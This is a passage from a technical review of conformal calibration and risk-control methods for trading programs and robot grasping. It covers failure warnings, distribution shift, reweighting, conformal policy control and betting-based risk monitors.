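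He also stresses that he chose to split the data by year only after seeing the results, so the split suggests a hypothesis for a later test. His registration forbade reporting a favourable part of the period, and he reports this split because it is unfavourable. The split does show that his registered check could pass despite a 16-point failure lasting a year, because the check only required overall coverage within five percentage points of the target. Without the cap, such a failure would have almost doubled the positions, as in the example in which Kelly growth fell to zero.

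Ryan's development results seem to contradict Schmitt's, because methods that adapted faster earned less. ACI, for example, reduced growth by 1.6 percentage points a year, although the 95% interval for this difference includes zero. But the two studies use intervals differently. A VaR forecast has to be at the right level every day, while under a binding cap only the relative widths for the eight funds affect the positions. Under such a cap, intervals that are too narrow for every fund do little damage, but random changes in their widths cause unnecessary trades.

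### Neither study tests a limit on gross loss

Schmitt and Ryan both measure coverage, which differs from the simulated trader's gross loss. Schmitt's forecasts involve no trades. Ryan's program trades and pays costs, but its main version has no rule that responds to the money it loses.

The drawdown control in his second version comes closer. Returns should fall below the intervals 12.5% of the time. If they do so more often over 21 days, the program reduces all its positions in proportion. At a rate of 18.75% it halves them, and it never cuts them to less than a quarter. The program applies this reduction before the cap, so in 2022 the positions it held typically shrank only once the reduction exceeded about 55%.

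During development, this control lowered the largest drawdown from 27.7% to 20.3%. Ryan compared it with 40 versions that made the same reductions at shifted times, and none had a drawdown as small. In the final test it again lowered the drawdown, but it also reduced the Sharpe ratio, so it failed the criterion he had registered. The control offers no guarantee, and its feedback is late because the outcome of each forecast is known only after 21 trading days. In the development data, the signal tended to peak during the recovery after a shock, so the program sold near the bottom.

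Chen and colleagues used real share and bond prices, but their method limits CVaR rather than the gross loss. None of these studies tests the gross-loss rule on real prices with trading costs, so the main evidence for it in trading is still the simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues.

A program can meet a target for interval coverage and still far exceed a limit on gross loss. In the final test, the main version of Ryan's program made a profit and its intervals had nearly perfect coverage, but its volatility was 26.4% a year. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed daily returns, its gross loss, measured daily, would have been about 160% of the account a year. To meet a limit of 25%, it would have had to cut its positions to about a sixth of their size.

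A test on real prices could show how much profit remains after costs, how often overnight price gaps cause losses that the cautious setting can't prevent, and how much of the permitted loss falls in periods like 2022.

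## Calibrating on past trials: warnings before failed grasps

The conformal controller becomes more conservative only after losses, so a robot that uses it has to drop items before it slows down. In a second family of rules, an engineer uses recorded trials to choose λ once, before the robot starts work. This gives a guarantee about the next decision instead of the long-run average.

### The calibration formula

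Lekeufack and colleagues describe this version alongside their controller. Suppose the engineer has $n$ past trials, and let $\ell_i(\lambda)$ be the loss, between 0 and 1, that the setting λ would have caused in trial $i$. She chooses the boldest setting whose average past loss is slightly below the target:

$$\hat\lambda=\sup\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i(\lambda)\le\varepsilon-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n}\Big\}.$$

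The subtracted term makes room for one very bad case. Rearranging the condition gives

$$\frac{\ell_1(\lambda)+\dots+\ell_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon,$$

so the average has to meet the target even after she adds an imaginary trial in which everything fails. With ε = 0.05 and 1,000 trials, the observed average can be at most 0.05 − 0.95/1,000 = 4.905%. With 100 trials it can be at most 4.05%. With 19 trials the limit is 0.05 − 0.95/19 = 0, so only a setting without any loss in all 19 qualifies. With fewer than 19, no setting qualifies and she has to use the most cautious one.

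We can see why the formula works by comparing the first engineer with a second who already has the result of the next trial. The second engineer picks the boldest setting whose average loss over all $n+1$ trials is at most ε. Her choice depends on which trials are in the collection but not on their order. If the trials are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at her setting is that average, which is at most ε. The first engineer lacks the last result but assumed the worst possible value for it, so her setting cannot be bolder than the second engineer's. If the loss never falls when λ rises, the first engineer's loss on the next trial cannot be larger than the second's either.

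That last step fails when a less cautious setting can have a lower loss. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, suggests replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. A trial with losses of 0%, 10% and 4% at slow, medium and fast speeds then counts as 0%, 10% and 10%. This restores the guarantee but may leave the belt slower than necessary. If the original loss never falls as the setting becomes less cautious, the trials are independent, and losses don't tend to jump at one particular setting, the formula keeps the expected loss close to the limit. The expected loss is then at least ε − 2/(n + 1), which puts it between 4.8% and 5% with 1,000 trials.

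### Losses at settings that nobody tried

The formula needs the loss of every trial at every setting, including settings that nobody used at the time. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that this restricts where the method applies.

This is a small problem for a trader, because a recorded forecast and the return that followed show what the program would have done at any λ and how much it would have lost, as long as its own orders would not have moved the price. With an annual loss limit of 25%, a maximum hourly loss of 2% and one year of data, she would choose the boldest setting whose gross loss over that year was at most about 23%. She needs at least 141 trading hours of data, or about a month. The main obstacle is that the hours are not exchangeable, because turbulent ones cluster.

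In a factory, a minute recorded at half speed doesn't show how many grasps would have failed at full speed, and nobody can run the same minute again. A simulator can replay the same items in the same positions at every speed, but the guarantee then covers the next simulated minute. It carries over to the real belt only if real and simulated minutes are exchangeable, which they aren't if the simulated gripper has slightly too much friction. *Learn then Test* avoids this problem by letting the engineer test each speed on a separate batch of real trials.

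Warnings avoid the problem. Suppose a program predicts each grasp's chance of failure and warns if it is above λ. A larger λ is riskier because it produces fewer warnings. If the robot attempts every grasp during the recording period, the predicted chance and outcome of each attempt show whether any given λ would have missed a failure. The loss is 1 for a failure without a warning and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can turn a warned failure into a missed one but not the reverse, so the loss never decreases as λ rises, as the proof requires.

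### Limiting missed warnings

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate warnings this way, using only the failures in the recorded data. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 failed grasps and wants to miss at most 5% of failures. The formula allows at most 100 × 0.05 − 1 = 4 misses among the 99. The engineer therefore sets the threshold at the 95th smallest predicted chance of success, and the program warns at or below it. If the next grasp is going to fail, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks among the failures, and the program misses it only if it ranks in the top five.

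Luo and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version. Their proof needs more than 19 recorded failures for a 5% target, and they find that about 30 are enough for good results.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a data set from Dex-Net 4.0, a research system for picking objects out of bins. The data came from simulated attempts to pick up synthetic objects with a two-fingered gripper. A neural network had predicted each grasp's chance of success from the object's three-dimensional shape. The researchers calibrated the method on half of the data, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

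With a target of 5%, the program missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When random numbers replaced the network's predictions, the miss rate still met its target, but the program gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. As with the conformal controller, a useless predictor reduces output but doesn't break the guarantee.

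The 5% is a share of failed grasps, not of all grasps or of grasps without a warning. The usefulness of the warnings therefore depends on how often the robot fails. The table applies the measured rates (5% missed, 11% false alarms) to 1,000 grasps.

| Grasps that would fail | Warnings | Share of warnings that are false | Failures among grasps without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 127 | 85% | 0.1% |
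| 10% | 194 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 530 | 10% | 5.3% |

Counting this way lets the engineer collect failures deliberately. Luo and colleagues changed the proportion of dangerous cases in a set of driving data and found no real change in performance, because the threshold depends only on the dangerous cases.

### After the warning

No robot reacted to a warning in the grasping test, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after one. A real robot could skip the item, try another grasp or pass the item to a person.

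Skipping every grasp that triggers a warning may leave more good grasps than slowing the belt, although someone has to deal with the skipped items. In the simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, the robot attempts ten grasps per period at full speed and fails two. If the Dex-Net rates applied there, skipping would leave 7.1 good grasps and 0.1 failures, a failure share of 1.4%. Attempts in this simulation grow with the square root of the belt's speed, so running it at quarter speed halves them to five per period. With a 5% failure rate, that leaves 4.75 good grasps. The estimate for skipping is probably too optimistic, because a network that uses an object's shape may not predict failures caused by bad timing on a fast belt.

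The limit can fail when the program searches for a grasp that produces no warning. Suppose the robot cannot lift an object with any grasp, and its program evaluates up to 20 different grasps, stopping when one passes without a warning. If each grasp has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. For the limit to hold, the calibration data would have to come from grasps chosen by the same search.

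Warnings also reduce the data available for the next calibration, since a grasp that the robot never attempts has no recorded outcome. The factory can collect some of the missing data by ignoring the warnings for a small random sample of grasps, if a failure costs little enough.

### A guarantee for one data set

Luo and colleagues' guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a factory might have collected. If there is a single threshold and failures are independent, calibrating on 99 recorded failures with four allowed misses gives an average true miss rate of 5%, but the rate is above 5% for about 44% of factories and above 8% for nearly one in ten. With only 19 recorded failures and no allowed misses, about 38% of factories exceed 5%, and 14% exceed 10%.

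A factory calibrates its threshold on only one data set and may then use it for millions of grasps. If the threshold is bad, the factory stays over its risk limit for as long as it uses that threshold.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, make this objection to the work of Luo and colleagues. In a simple simulated example, conformal calibration met a 5% target on average, but many of the individual predictors did not. Luo and colleagues reply, in effect, that how much this matters depends on the user. A driver will rarely face more than one imminent collision, so an average over data sets and situations suits her, while a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry. A factory is in a similar position to the fleet company.

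In their own driving results, at a target of 6%, the variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits was 0.0014. They call this very low, and it does suggest that misses don't come in large clusters. But it corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, part of which comes from the small number of dangerous cases in each test.

Farid and colleagues use *PAC-Bayes* bounds instead, which hold for most single data sets. They train a range of slightly different neural networks and pick one at random for each test. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data,

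$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{error on the data}+\sqrt{\frac{D+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Both errors are averages over the networks, and $N$ is the number of trials. $D$ measures how far training moved the networks from a starting version chosen without using those trials. Even with $D=0$ and δ = 1%, the square root is 27 percentage points for 50 trials and 3.1 for 5,000. The method therefore needs far more data than conformal calibration, and it assumes independent trials.

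Luo and colleagues use a general-purpose inequality to compare the two kinds of guarantee. For a 5% limit on the miss rate that holds with 90% probability, it requires at least 461 recorded failures, even if the program misses none of them. A factory that only has to set a threshold needs far fewer, as a direct calculation shows. If a threshold's true miss rate were above 5%, the chance of catching 45 independent failures in a row would be below 0.95⁴⁵, which is just under 10%. So 45 recorded failures are enough if the engineer sets the threshold to catch all of them. With 99, she can allow one miss instead of the four that the average guarantee permits. The stronger guarantee causes some extra false alarms, which seems a good trade for a threshold she will use for years.

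### Trials with real mugs and a drone

Farid and colleagues tested their predictors on real robots. In one test, an arm with a camera on its wrist had to lift one of three mugs off a table. A trial counted as a failure if the arm didn't lift the mug or if the gripper first pressed on it with more than 20 newtons. They trained the starting version of the predictor on 5,000 simulated scenes and computed the bound from 5,000 more. Then they ran 30 trials with real mugs for each of three control policies of different quality.

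| Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | False alarms with real mugs | Missed failures with real mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 12% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| about 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| nearly half | 14.2% | 11.8% | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Farid and colleagues let the arm continue after each warning to see whether it would fail. With real mugs, the middle policy's error rate was 13.3%, slightly above the 13% bound. They suggest that the small number of trials or differences between real and simulated camera images might explain this. Four errors in 30 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 31%, so there were too few trials to show whether the bound holds.

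In the other test, a small drone flew among obstacles and landed when the predictor gave a warning. The researchers then repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. In 30 flights, the predictor caught all 11 crashes and gave three false alarms. This test is the better evidence that warnings can prevent damage, but with only 11 crashes, a true miss rate of up to about 24% would still be consistent with these results.

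The bounds in the table count missed failures and false alarms together, which can be misleading when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of trials fail and the predictor with the fewest errors never warns. They therefore also derive separate bounds for the two kinds of error.

They expect difficulties with policies that succeed 99.9% of the time, because these produce few failures to learn from. This may be manageable for a simple threshold. A robot that fails once in 1,000 grasps needs about 45,000 grasps to produce 45 failures, which is 150 hours of work at 300 grasps an hour. But those failures only help if they are independent.

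### The same object, again and again

Failures in bin picking often repeat. In *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking*, Sanders, Danielczuk and colleagues (2020) explain that a failed grasp often leaves the bin unchanged. The camera then records nearly the same image, and the program chooses the same grasp again. For example, a piece of fabric can look smooth enough for a suction cup, but air passes through tiny holes in it and the cup can't hold on. A depth camera measures only distance, so it cannot detect the holes.

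A real robot running Dex-Net 4.0 failed on 76 of 576 picks. Fifty-one of the failures were with the suction gripper, most often because of an uneven surface. The other 25 were with the two-fingered gripper, and in 24 of those the object slipped. In attempts with 12 objects chosen because they tend to cause repeated failures, including a loofah, a shirt and a can opener, the robot succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary objects.

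Such repeats violate exchangeability if the engineer treats every attempt as a separate trial. Suppose her 100 recorded failures come from ten objects that each failed ten times with the same predicted chance of success. For a 5% target the formula allows four misses, but a threshold that misses one of an object's failures misses all ten, so it has to catch every failure. A failure on a new object then gets no warning if its predicted chance of success is higher than those of all ten old objects. The probability of that is 1 in 11, or 9%, almost twice the target, because the 100 failures provide only ten independent pieces of evidence.

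Luo and colleagues avoided this in their driving data by taking one randomly chosen vehicle path from each scene. A factory could likewise keep one failed attempt per object. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, use all the data instead. They calibrate a program that turns written requirements into control software. They group requirements that have the same meaning but different wording, treat each group as one trial, and average the losses within it, so only the groups have to be exchangeable. For a robot, each object would be a group. A 5% target then needs at least 19 objects that have caused failures, so the ten in the example are too few.

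Repeats also matter after calibration. Luo and colleagues' guarantee applies to each new grasp separately and doesn't require new grasps to be independent of each other, so misses can come in runs. Suppose 100 problem objects arrive, and the program warns about 95 of them at the first attempt, so the robot changes its approach. It gives no warning about the other five, and the robot repeats the same bad grasp ten times on each. The program has missed 5% of the objects but 50 of the 145 failing grasps, or about a third.

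The remedy is to give the robot a memory of failed grasps. In the most successful version that Sanders and colleagues tried, the robot responds to a failure by trying the other gripper near the same spot. If that fails too, it avoids that area with both grippers. They filled the bin with the 12 difficult objects and ran ten trials for each version. The number of failures followed directly by another failure fell from 2.42 to 0.38 per object picked, and successful picks rose from 81 to 168 an hour. That is a much larger gain than a better warning threshold is likely to bring, and it requires no statistical guarantee. But the memory changes which grasps the robot attempts, so the engineer has to calibrate the warnings with it switched on.

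### Alarms during a movement

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns learned policies that control a whole task, such as opening a drawer, rather than a single grasp. A detector monitors the robot as it moves and raises an alarm if something seems to be going wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic moment-to-moment behaviour with one for lack of progress on the task. It reports that this combination led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector, in simulation and on real robots.

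Many of these detectors learn only from successful runs, which are much easier to collect than failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) focuses on this approach. The simplest way to calibrate a detector is to record the highest alarm score in each of 99 successful runs and set the alarm level at the 95th smallest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm.

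*FailureSpot* (2026) uses an alarm level that changes during the task, because scores also vary in the course of a normal run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the level constant because some of its tasks vary greatly in length. Its detector raises an alarm if either of two scores exceeds its level. If each level allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the two together could cause them in up to 10%. *VLA-FAIL* includes tests on six real tasks, but one of the main comparisons in those tests uses measures that don't depend on the alarm level. That comparison shows which score best separates successes from failures, but it doesn't test whether the calibrated alarm stays within its intended false-alarm rate.

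Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, the reverse of Luo and colleagues' guarantee. A detector that never raises an alarm would therefore meet a guarantee based on successful runs. Such a guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the recorded ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies how to keep these detectors reliable when conditions change.

The alarm also has to come early enough to prevent damage. An alarm that comes after the gripper has crushed a box is too late, even though it may count as a correct detection. The drone in Farid and colleagues' test needed half a second to stop, so the predictor had to detect a coming crash ten camera images ahead. For *FailureSpot*, people went through each recording frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for instance by missing the object or getting stuck. The evaluation can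 then compare that time with the time of the alarm.

A factory that also wants to limit missed failures has to record failures and calibrate on them separately. The two limits may be incompatible. With the Dex-Net network, for example, no threshold would keep both missed failures and false alarms at or below 5%.

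## When the data change after calibration

Calibration on past trials protects a factory or a trader only while future cases resemble the recorded ones. When they no longer do, the right correction depends on what has changed, and some changes can be detected only through losses.

### Four kinds of change

The simplest change, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, is in the mix of inputs. A factory that used to handle mostly boxes starts to receive many more bags, but each bag is as hard to grip as before. For a trader, turbulent hours become more common, but a given forecast in a turbulent hour is still as useful as it was.

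The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. A torn suction cup makes the robot drop boxes that it used to lift. In a market, competitors may discover the signal behind a forecast and trade on it first, so that trading on the same forecast no longer makes money.

Either change can happen slowly. A suction cup wears out over weeks, and a forecast may lose its value over years. This *drift* is hard to notice because no single day looks unusual.

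Finally, the system's own decisions can change the data. A new grasping program may often choose a grip that the old one rarely tried, so there are few records of how that grip performs. A trading program that increases its orders tenfold may start to move prices, which it did not do while its operator was collecting data.

### How much harm a change can do

One bound covers all four cases. The *total variation distance* $D$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If 2% of the old items were torn bags and 6% of the new ones are, $D$ is at least 0.04. For a loss between 0 and $B$,

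$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\ell]+D\,B.$$

If the loss is 1 for a failed grasp and 0 otherwise, failure is an event, so its probability can rise by at most $D$. For any other loss, the expected value is the area under the curve that gives the probability of a loss above each level from 0 to $B$. This probability can rise by at most $D$ at each level, so the area can grow by at most $D$ times $B$.

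With $B=1$ and $D=0.05$, a guarantee of at most 5% failures weakens to at most 10%. The failure rate does rise by the full 5 percentage points if 5% of the items are replaced by a product the robot always drops, and the robot never dropped the items that were replaced.

The bound is much worse for a trader, because her largest loss is far above her average loss. If she can lose at most 2% in an hour, $D=0.05$ raises the bound by 0.1 percentage points an hour, so a limit of 25% a year becomes about 200%.

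The bound is often too pessimistic. Suppose 20% of bags and 4.2% of other items fail, and the share of bags rises from 5% to 50%. If nothing else changes, $D$ is 0.45 and the bound is 50%, but the failure rate rises only from 5% to about 12%.

Engineers rarely know $D$. They can compare how often bags or heavy items occur in the old and new records, but each comparison only shows that $D$ is at least a certain size, because the frequency of some unchecked event may differ more. $D$ also concerns future cases, for which engineers have no data when they install a setting.

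The formula is more useful for planning. If she assumes that the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day, it moves by at most 0.05 in 50 days. She would then have to recalibrate every 50 days to keep the failure rate under 10%.

### Reweighting past cases

If only the inputs change and the engineer knows their new mix, she can correct for the change in advance. She gives each past case with input $x$ the weight

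$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is how much more common that input will be than it was.

Suppose she has records of 1,000 picks, 50 of them bags, and expects half of all future items to be bags. Each recorded bag gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and every other item gets 0.50/0.95 = 0.526. If 10 of the bags and 40 of the other items failed, the weighted failure rate is (10 × 10 + 40 × 0.526)/1,000 = 12.1%, compared with 5% unweighted.

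This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 picks should be, because half of its weight rests on 50 bags. The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{50\times 10^2+950\times 0.526^2}\approx 190.$$

The weighted records therefore give about as much information as 190 picks from the new mix. The true failure rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 18%.

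*Conformal Risk Control* includes a weighted version of its calibration formula, in which the imaginary failed trial that the formula adds also has a weight. This weight is 10 if the next item is a bag. With a 5% target, the weighted average of the recorded losses can be at most 4.05%, the same limit as for 100 unweighted trials.

That version needs a loss that never falls as decisions become bolder. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove a bound without this condition. The engineer has to choose among a finite number $m$ of settings, the $n$ past cases must be independent, and no weight may exceed a known maximum $W$. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can then exceed the target by

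$$W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

plus a further term for the chance that no setting qualifies. With 20 settings, 1,000 cases and a maximum weight of 10, these two terms come to 49 percentage points, so the bound is useless. Reducing them to one point takes about 2.4 million cases, compared with 24,000 if all weights are 1.

The engineer could cap the largest weights, but Aldirawi and colleagues warn that this generally biases the estimate. If she caps the weights at 5, the effective sample size rises from 190 to about 370. But bags then make up a third of the weighted records instead of half, and the estimated failure rate falls from 12.1% to 9.5%.

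Reweighting can't help with items the robot has never handled, because there are no records to reweight. If 10% of future items are a new product, they could add as much as 10 percentage points to the failure rate.

Reweighting also fails when the outcomes for the same inputs change. Suppose the suction weakens and every kind of item fails three times as often. The mix of items is the same as before, so all weights are 1 and the estimated failure rate stays at 5%, while the true rate is 15%. In principle the weights could depend on outcomes as well as inputs, but the engineer would then need to know how likely each outcome has become, which is what she is trying to find out.

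For a trader, the weights would depend on market conditions, much as in Schmitt's regime weighting for value-at-risk. But turbulent hours cluster, so 50 turbulent hours from one week contain much less information than 50 from different years, and the effective sample size doesn't reflect this.

### Conformal policy control

A change in the data is easier to correct for when the system's own new policy causes it. Prinster and colleagues point out that the operator can calculate exactly how likely the old and new policies are to choose an action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond to it. The ratio of these two probabilities is the weight.

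Suppose a robot can lift boxes by suction or by gripping their sides, and its failure rate must not exceed 5%. The old policy chooses at random, with a 90% chance of suction and a 10% chance of the side grip. A new policy, optimised for speed, chooses the side grip 70% of the time. In 1,000 picks under the old policy, 27 of 900 suction picks (3%) and 8 of 100 side grips (8%) failed, so the overall failure rate was 3.5%. Reweighting the two failure rates by how often the new policy chooses each method gives an estimated 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.5%, which is over the limit.

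Conformal policy control finds a compromise between the two. It requires a *safe reference policy*, one whose expected loss is within the limit, and here the old policy has that role. This is a weaker requirement than a setting that is safe in every possible sequence of events. The method then limits how much more likely than the old policy the robot may be to take any action. With a limit β on this likelihood ratio, the probability of an action $a$ becomes

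$$\pi_\beta(a)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big).$$

For β = 2, the side grip's value falls from 0.7 to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and suction's stays at 0.3. Dividing both by their sum of 0.5 gives probabilities of 40% for the side grip and 60% for suction. The result matches the old policy when β is small enough and the new policy when it is large enough.

| Limit β | Share of side grips | Estimated failure rate | With an imaginary failure added |
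|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (old policy) | 10% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 7 (new policy) | 70% | 6.5% | 7.1% |

The last column includes one extra failed pick with the largest weight any action could have. The method starts with the smallest β and raises it until the value in this column would exceed the limit, so it stops at about 1.5.

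An engineer who estimates the risk of many policies and takes the boldest one that looks safe tends to pick one whose estimate is too low by luck. Searching from safe to bold reduces this danger, because a value of β qualifies only if every smaller value that the method checked has also passed.

With many possible actions, the program cannot calculate all the new probabilities. It uses *rejection sampling* instead. The new policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it with probability

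$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}\right)$$

or else asks for another proposal. With β = 1.5, it accepts every suction pick and about 21% of side grips. It therefore accepts 45% of all proposals, and a third of those are side grips, as intended. Rejections cost only computing time, since the robot doesn't move until the program has accepted an action.

The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

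$$\varepsilon+\max(\varepsilon,\,B-\varepsilon)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how much β would change on average, relative to its size, if the engineer replaced one recorded case with another. If ε = 5%, $B=1$ and $s$ = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The proof needs the policy to change smoothly with β, and a limit on the likelihood ratio ensures this automatically. Prinster and colleagues also propose a method that varies the loss instead of the policy, and its guarantee requires the loss itself to be smooth, which depends on the unknown environment.

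The robot can never take an action that the old policy never took, because β times zero is zero. This seriously restricts a trading program that always makes the same decision for the same forecast. If the old program always stayed out at a certain forecast, the new one could never buy at that forecast. To avoid this, the old program would have to make some of its decisions at random.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a program that chose which records to learn from in three data sets, one of them about robot-arm movements. They artificially marked some records as off limits and allowed up to 20% of the program's choices to be off-limits records. The method kept these choices to the limit while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases the predictions were better than without a limit.

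In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposals became invalid. With it, the share of invalid proposals stayed under control, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits of 20% or 60% are much looser than the 5% in the belt example, so these results don't show how much freedom a stricter limit would leave.

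### A high-probability version

Conformal policy control limits only the expected loss, but Guo and colleagues aim for a stronger, high-probability guarantee. Each time the program updates its policy, they want the new policy's risk to be within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their method estimates the risk of every policy on a fixed list and adds a safety margin. To find the margin, the program multiplies each past case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution. It adds up the results for each policy and records the largest total. It repeats this many times (2,000 in some of the tests) and sets the margin so that a share 1 − δ of these largest totals are at or below it. If the margin is 1.2 percentage points, a policy needs an estimated risk of at most 3.8% to qualify under a 5% limit. If none qualifies, the program uses a policy already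 known to be safe.

A single margin covers all the policies at once, so the program can choose any that qualifies. *Learn then Test* typically divides δ among the candidates, which makes it very conservative when there are many.

Exact weights are hard to compute after several updates, because the records then come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results. The calculation requires a sum over every order in which the cases could have occurred, and the number of orders soon becomes enormous. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all past policies as one mixture, but their guarantee holds only for exact weights. Guo and colleagues approximate them from a table of how likely each policy was to take each recorded action, rescaling the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. In their tests, the remaining error was small.

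The stronger guarantee is only *asymptotic*. As records accumulate, the chance of exceeding the limit eventually becomes no larger than about δ, but the guarantee does not bound that chance for any particular number of records. The proof also assumes that the policies stabilize over time.

In one test on recorded stock-market data, the program repeatedly chose one of six assets and was allowed at most a 10% chance of choosing the one that then performed worst. A random choice would do so 17% of the time. The program started with 300 records and added 50 at each update. Over 500 runs, the method had a lower risk than the alternatives and appeared to meet its guarantee at δ = 0.1. But the loss doesn't measure money, so a program that always chose the second-worst asset would have a loss of zero, even in a crash.

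Neither paper tests a running trading system or a working robot. Both assume a *stationary environment*, in which only the policy changes. Situations must keep occurring with the same frequencies, and a given action in a given situation must always have the same chance of success.

This assumption is hard to meet in markets. The volatility of the S&P 500 fund in Ryan's test nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. Other traders also adapt, and if a program's orders move prices, the result of a purchase depends on how much the program has already bought. A factory environment may be nearly stationary between two maintenance checks, but not over the whole life of a gripper. Prinster and colleagues say that if the situations begin to shift, the user may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk, and they recommend monitoring for such shifts.

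### Alarms when the risk exceeds its limit

A monitor can detect harmful changes without a model of what has changed. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, base theirs on an imaginary gambler who bets that the risk is above its limit ε. She starts with one unit of money, and after each observed loss $\ell_t$ her wealth changes to

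$$M_t=M_{t-1}\big(1+b_t(\ell_t-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The bettor must choose the size of her bet, $b_t$, before she sees the loss. If the expected loss is within the limit at every step, the game is fair or unfavourable to her, so her chance of ever turning one unit into 1/δ units is at most δ. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/δ units, which is 10 for δ = 0.1.

For example, suppose the limit is 5%, the bet is always 2 and each grasp has a loss of 0 or 1. A successful grasp multiplies her wealth by 0.9 and a failed one by 2.9. Three failures in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. If one failure is followed by ten successes, her wealth returns to about one unit.

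The limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs. An engineer who instead ran a separate statistical test every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Timans and colleagues point out that an alarm may stop a production line, so false ones can be expensive.

How quickly the monitor reacts depends mainly on how far the risk is above its limit. The rough averages below are for a 5% limit, δ = 0.1, and a gambler who has one unit when the change happens and makes the best possible bets.

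| True failure rate | Grasps until the alarm | Time at 300 grasps an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 2,300 | nearly 8 hours |
| 10% | about 110 | 22 minutes |
| 20% | about 16 | 3 minutes |

A long quiet period can delay the alarm. If the gambler keeps betting 2 while only 2% of grasps fail, her wealth shrinks by about 8% per grasp, and after 1,000 grasps almost nothing is left. If the failure rate then jumps to 20%, she needs about 650 more grasps to reach 10 units. This resembles how the conformal controller tends to allow more risk as a quiet period goes on.

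To reduce the problem, Timans and colleagues have the gambler bet nothing while the average past loss is below the limit, and the average can cover only a window of recent losses. In the same example, an average over all past grasps would rise above 5% only about 200 grasps after the jump, while an average over the last 50 would take about nine. But a shorter window makes the monitor more sensitive to chance.

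The tests of the monitor used a risk limit and δ of 10% each and several kinds of data, including satellite images from five consecutive years and measurements from a slowly wearing naval gas turbine, the closest case to a worn gripper. An alarm based on the plain running average of losses often went off too early. The methods with a guaranteed limit on false alarms reacted later, and the betting method had the shortest delays among them on the satellite images. None of the monitors could raise an alarm during the first 100 or so observations, which they used to stabilise their averages.

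A trader who rarely trades would wait much longer for an alarm. Suppose a trader without skill keeps λ fixed at 0.075, which matches a gross-loss limit of 25% a year at normal volatility. If volatility doubles, she loses at a rate of 50% a year. By a rough calculation, the alarm would come after about three months even with the best bets, and by then her losses would exceed her allowance by about 6% of capital.

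### Compared with the feedback rule

Timans and colleagues observe that Rolling Risk Control accumulates evidence similar to their monitor's but uses it to adjust a setting instead of raising an alarm. The conformal controller does the same.

The controller does better than the monitor for the trader whose market has become twice as volatile. With a step size of 1, it lowers λ from 0.075 to 0.0375 without anyone having to notice that volatility has changed or decide what to do about it. At the new λ, she again loses 25% a year. By the bookkeeping identity, she loses 0.0375/1 = 3.75% of her capital beyond her allowance during the adjustment.

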